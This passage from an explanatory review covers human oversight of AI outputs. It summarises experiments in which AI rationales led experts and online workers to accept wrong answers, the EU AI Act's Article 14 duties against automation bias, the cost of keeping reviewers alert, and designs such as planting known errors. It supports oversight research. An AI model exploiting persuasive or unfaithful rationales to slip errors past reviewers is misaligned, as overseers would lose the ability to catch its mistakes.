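| Expert disagreed with the AI | 44% | 10% |
| Expert changed own rating | 21% | 17% |

These figures give a d′ of about 1.1. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. But each expert had already rated the videos independently, so an expert who disagreed with a wrong AI score was right to leave a correct rating unchanged. Only 17% of the changes made after seeing an altered score moved towards it and away from the correct answer. These changes affected about 11 of the 312 ratings, even though the experts did not object to more than half of the altered scores. Rating the videos first may have protected them, but the study can't confirm this because no group saw the AI's scores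 first.

The AI also caught a mistake that all 12 experts had missed, in a biology video that placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. One expert admitted to lacking the knowledge to judge it. On the scores the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment, though some of that gain may have come from rating the videos a second time. The researchers had altered more than a fifth of the scores, which made errors far from rare, and had warned the experts to verify the AI's output.

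### Evidence without the argument

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether people check facts better with an AI's evidence or with its full explanation. They collected 1,918 sentences written by the AI model Gemini and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted sources, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Separate groups of online workers then judged the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. Each group saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

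| Shown to the workers | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 84–86% | Significantly lower than with nothing |

Evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The full explanation helped more when the AI was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, neither the verdict alone nor evidence and reasoning without a verdict significantly reduced accuracy. The harm may therefore come from combining a verdict with an argument. But each of these results compares one format with no help, so they don't establish that adding reasons to a bare verdict caused the harm.

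In a later round, when the same pool of workers had more practice, evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full explanation with a confidence score made them less accurate than they were without help. Their unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Better workers may have been more likely to return, so practice might not account for the whole change. Still, like the skin-disease experiment, the pattern suggests that help designed for beginners may be wrong for experts.

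Showing workers several arguments did not solve the problem in Shi and colleagues' study. In one condition, workers saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, workers' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points, so overall accuracy hardly changed. When Sonnet's preferred answer to a question about lying was wrong but the right one was also on the list, workers who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. Picking at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. Workers couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. The wrong answers or their rationales must have seemed more convincing.

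With the same form of help, workers' accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. They seem to have set a higher threshold for calling a plan unsafe. But the comparison was not randomised and had no verdict-only condition, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the rationales.

### The dispute over showing reasons

Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking AI models to explain their answers to users, and would have AI training courses warn against it. They compare AI systems with drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good trials show that patients benefit. On this view, a doctor needs to know how often an AI is wrong and in which kinds of cases, and a fluent explanation of one answer doesn't show either. Lack and colleagues also doubt that people use explanations to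 check answers, citing a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to the sources. That figure is a poor guide to how professionals behave, though, since most web searches matter much less than a diagnosis.

The opposing case rests partly on explanations that help people check an AI's answers. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's argument that only explanations that help people verify the answer can let people and AI do better together than either could alone. This standard is demanding, but some explanations meet it, as the factory heatmaps did.

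The case for rationales also rests on consent and accountability, which Lack and colleagues accept as valid moral concerns. A patient may want to know why a doctor recommends an operation, and someone refused a loan needs a specific reason to dispute. Reasons can also expose discrimination that a decision alone would not reveal, as they did in the lending experiment. But if a rationale is unfaithful, the applicant has the wrong reason to dispute and the organisation has a false record.

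Much of this dispute is about who should see an AI's reasons, and when. The studies support keeping persuasive text out of a reviewer's first look in high-stakes work, at least until a trial shows that it helps people catch errors, but they don't support withholding reasons from everyone. A reviewer can read the reasons after judging the case, and the organisation can keep them for an appeal or an investigation. People who investigate AI behaviour have a particularly strong claim to the raw chain of thought, because they read it as evidence about the model and don't have to accept its argument.

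### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal justice. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and monitor it, including for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret and override its output, and to stop the system. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

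The article doesn't require a written rationale. It mentions interpretation tools only as one thing to take into account, so a provider could try to meet the requirement with evidence, error rates or clear warnings about unsuitable cases. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

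These rules do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives their original start date as 2 August 2026, but later amendments postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

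Making people aware of automation bias may do little to reduce it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn that providers may try to meet the Act's awareness duty just by displaying a notice. In the Google DeepMind experiments, workers still relied too much on the AI's output after seeing several warnings that it could mislead them. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the duty falls on providers, although the organisation using the system controls workload, training and other causes of the bias. They recommend that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. They also warn about overcorrection, since a provider could comply by making reviewers distrust the system, and the people affected by its decisions would bear some of the harm from needless objections.

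### What it costs to stay alert

As AI improves and errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Some organisations may then rationally go without human review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

A simplified example, not taken from their research, shows why. Suppose that checking a case properly costs a reviewer effort worth 10 cents and catches half of the AI's errors. The reviewer receives a fee for each case, but loses it if an error they accepted comes to light. Checking is worth the effort only if

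fee × AI error rate × ½ ≥ 10 cents.

If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a fee of $2 is enough. At 1% the fee must be $20, and at 0.1% it must be $200. Real reviewers also care about patients and their own reputations, so they don't need such large payments. But the example shows how little a lazy reviewer risks when the AI is nearly always right.

The Wharton summary suggests using AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, so that people can concentrate on the cases where it is likely to fail. Jain and colleagues tried something similar by accepting the AI's confident verdicts and giving people only the uncertain ones. With evidence to help them, the people and the AI together reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But with this approach nobody reviews the AI's confident errors, which may include the rare failures that most need a human reviewer.

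### Design choices and their support

Organisations should report the share of AI errors that reviewers reject. This recommendation has the strongest support, because overall accuracy hid missed AI errors in several experiments. They should also report the share of correct AI answers that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the first measure.

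**Reviewers could record a first impression before seeing the AI's output.** The support for this is moderate and mixed, because the drawbacks of human-first review can outweigh its benefits when the AI is very reliable. A quick rating of how suspicious a case looks would take less effort than a full diagnosis, and it would keep a record of any doubt that later disappeared. This approach probably works best when all the evidence is available from the start. An evaluator of AI agents could similarly look at what the agent did before reading its explanation, although the studies described here did not test this.

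**Reviewers should see evidence before argument.** Research support for this is moderate for online workers checking facts, but only weak for experts. Passages quoted as evidence may have misled some of the physicians in Chanda's study, so reviewers should also be able to examine the original scan, document or log, not only the parts the AI selected.

Planting known errors among real cases is a well-supported way to measure detection but an untested way to improve it. In the mammography study with planted cancers, no radiologist reported recognising one as planted. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate a reviewer's catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points, which is less than 1% of the workload for someone who sees 11,000 cases a year. Planted errors also give reviewers feedback they otherwise lack and a reason to stay alert. In the payment example, if the AI errs in 0.1%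 of cases and managers plant errors in another 2%, the necessary fee falls from $200 to about $10. Planting errors is safe only if the organisation removes every one before it can affect anyone, and a high catch rate may not predict how well a reviewer detects kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

**An unexplained objection should trigger a second look.** The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from radiologists' half-second impressions and the nuclear crews who hesitated to act on their doubts. No experiment described here tested whether accepting unexplained objections helps people catch more AI errors. The case is stronger for experienced specialists than for people who judge AI behaviour, whose intuitions have had less chance to develop.

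The main drawback of this last choice is false alarms. Suppose the AI gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers object at the rates in the teaching-video study. They would raise about 9 correct objections and 98 mistaken ones. If each objection automatically reversed the AI's answer, reviewers would do far more harm than good. If a colleague instead spent five minutes checking each objection, the checks would take about nine hours, or one hour per real error raised. An hour is a short time to spend on catching a missed cancer, but probably too long for a misfiled invoice. The colleague should look at the case before reading the AI's rationale, since the same text could otherwise mislead them both.
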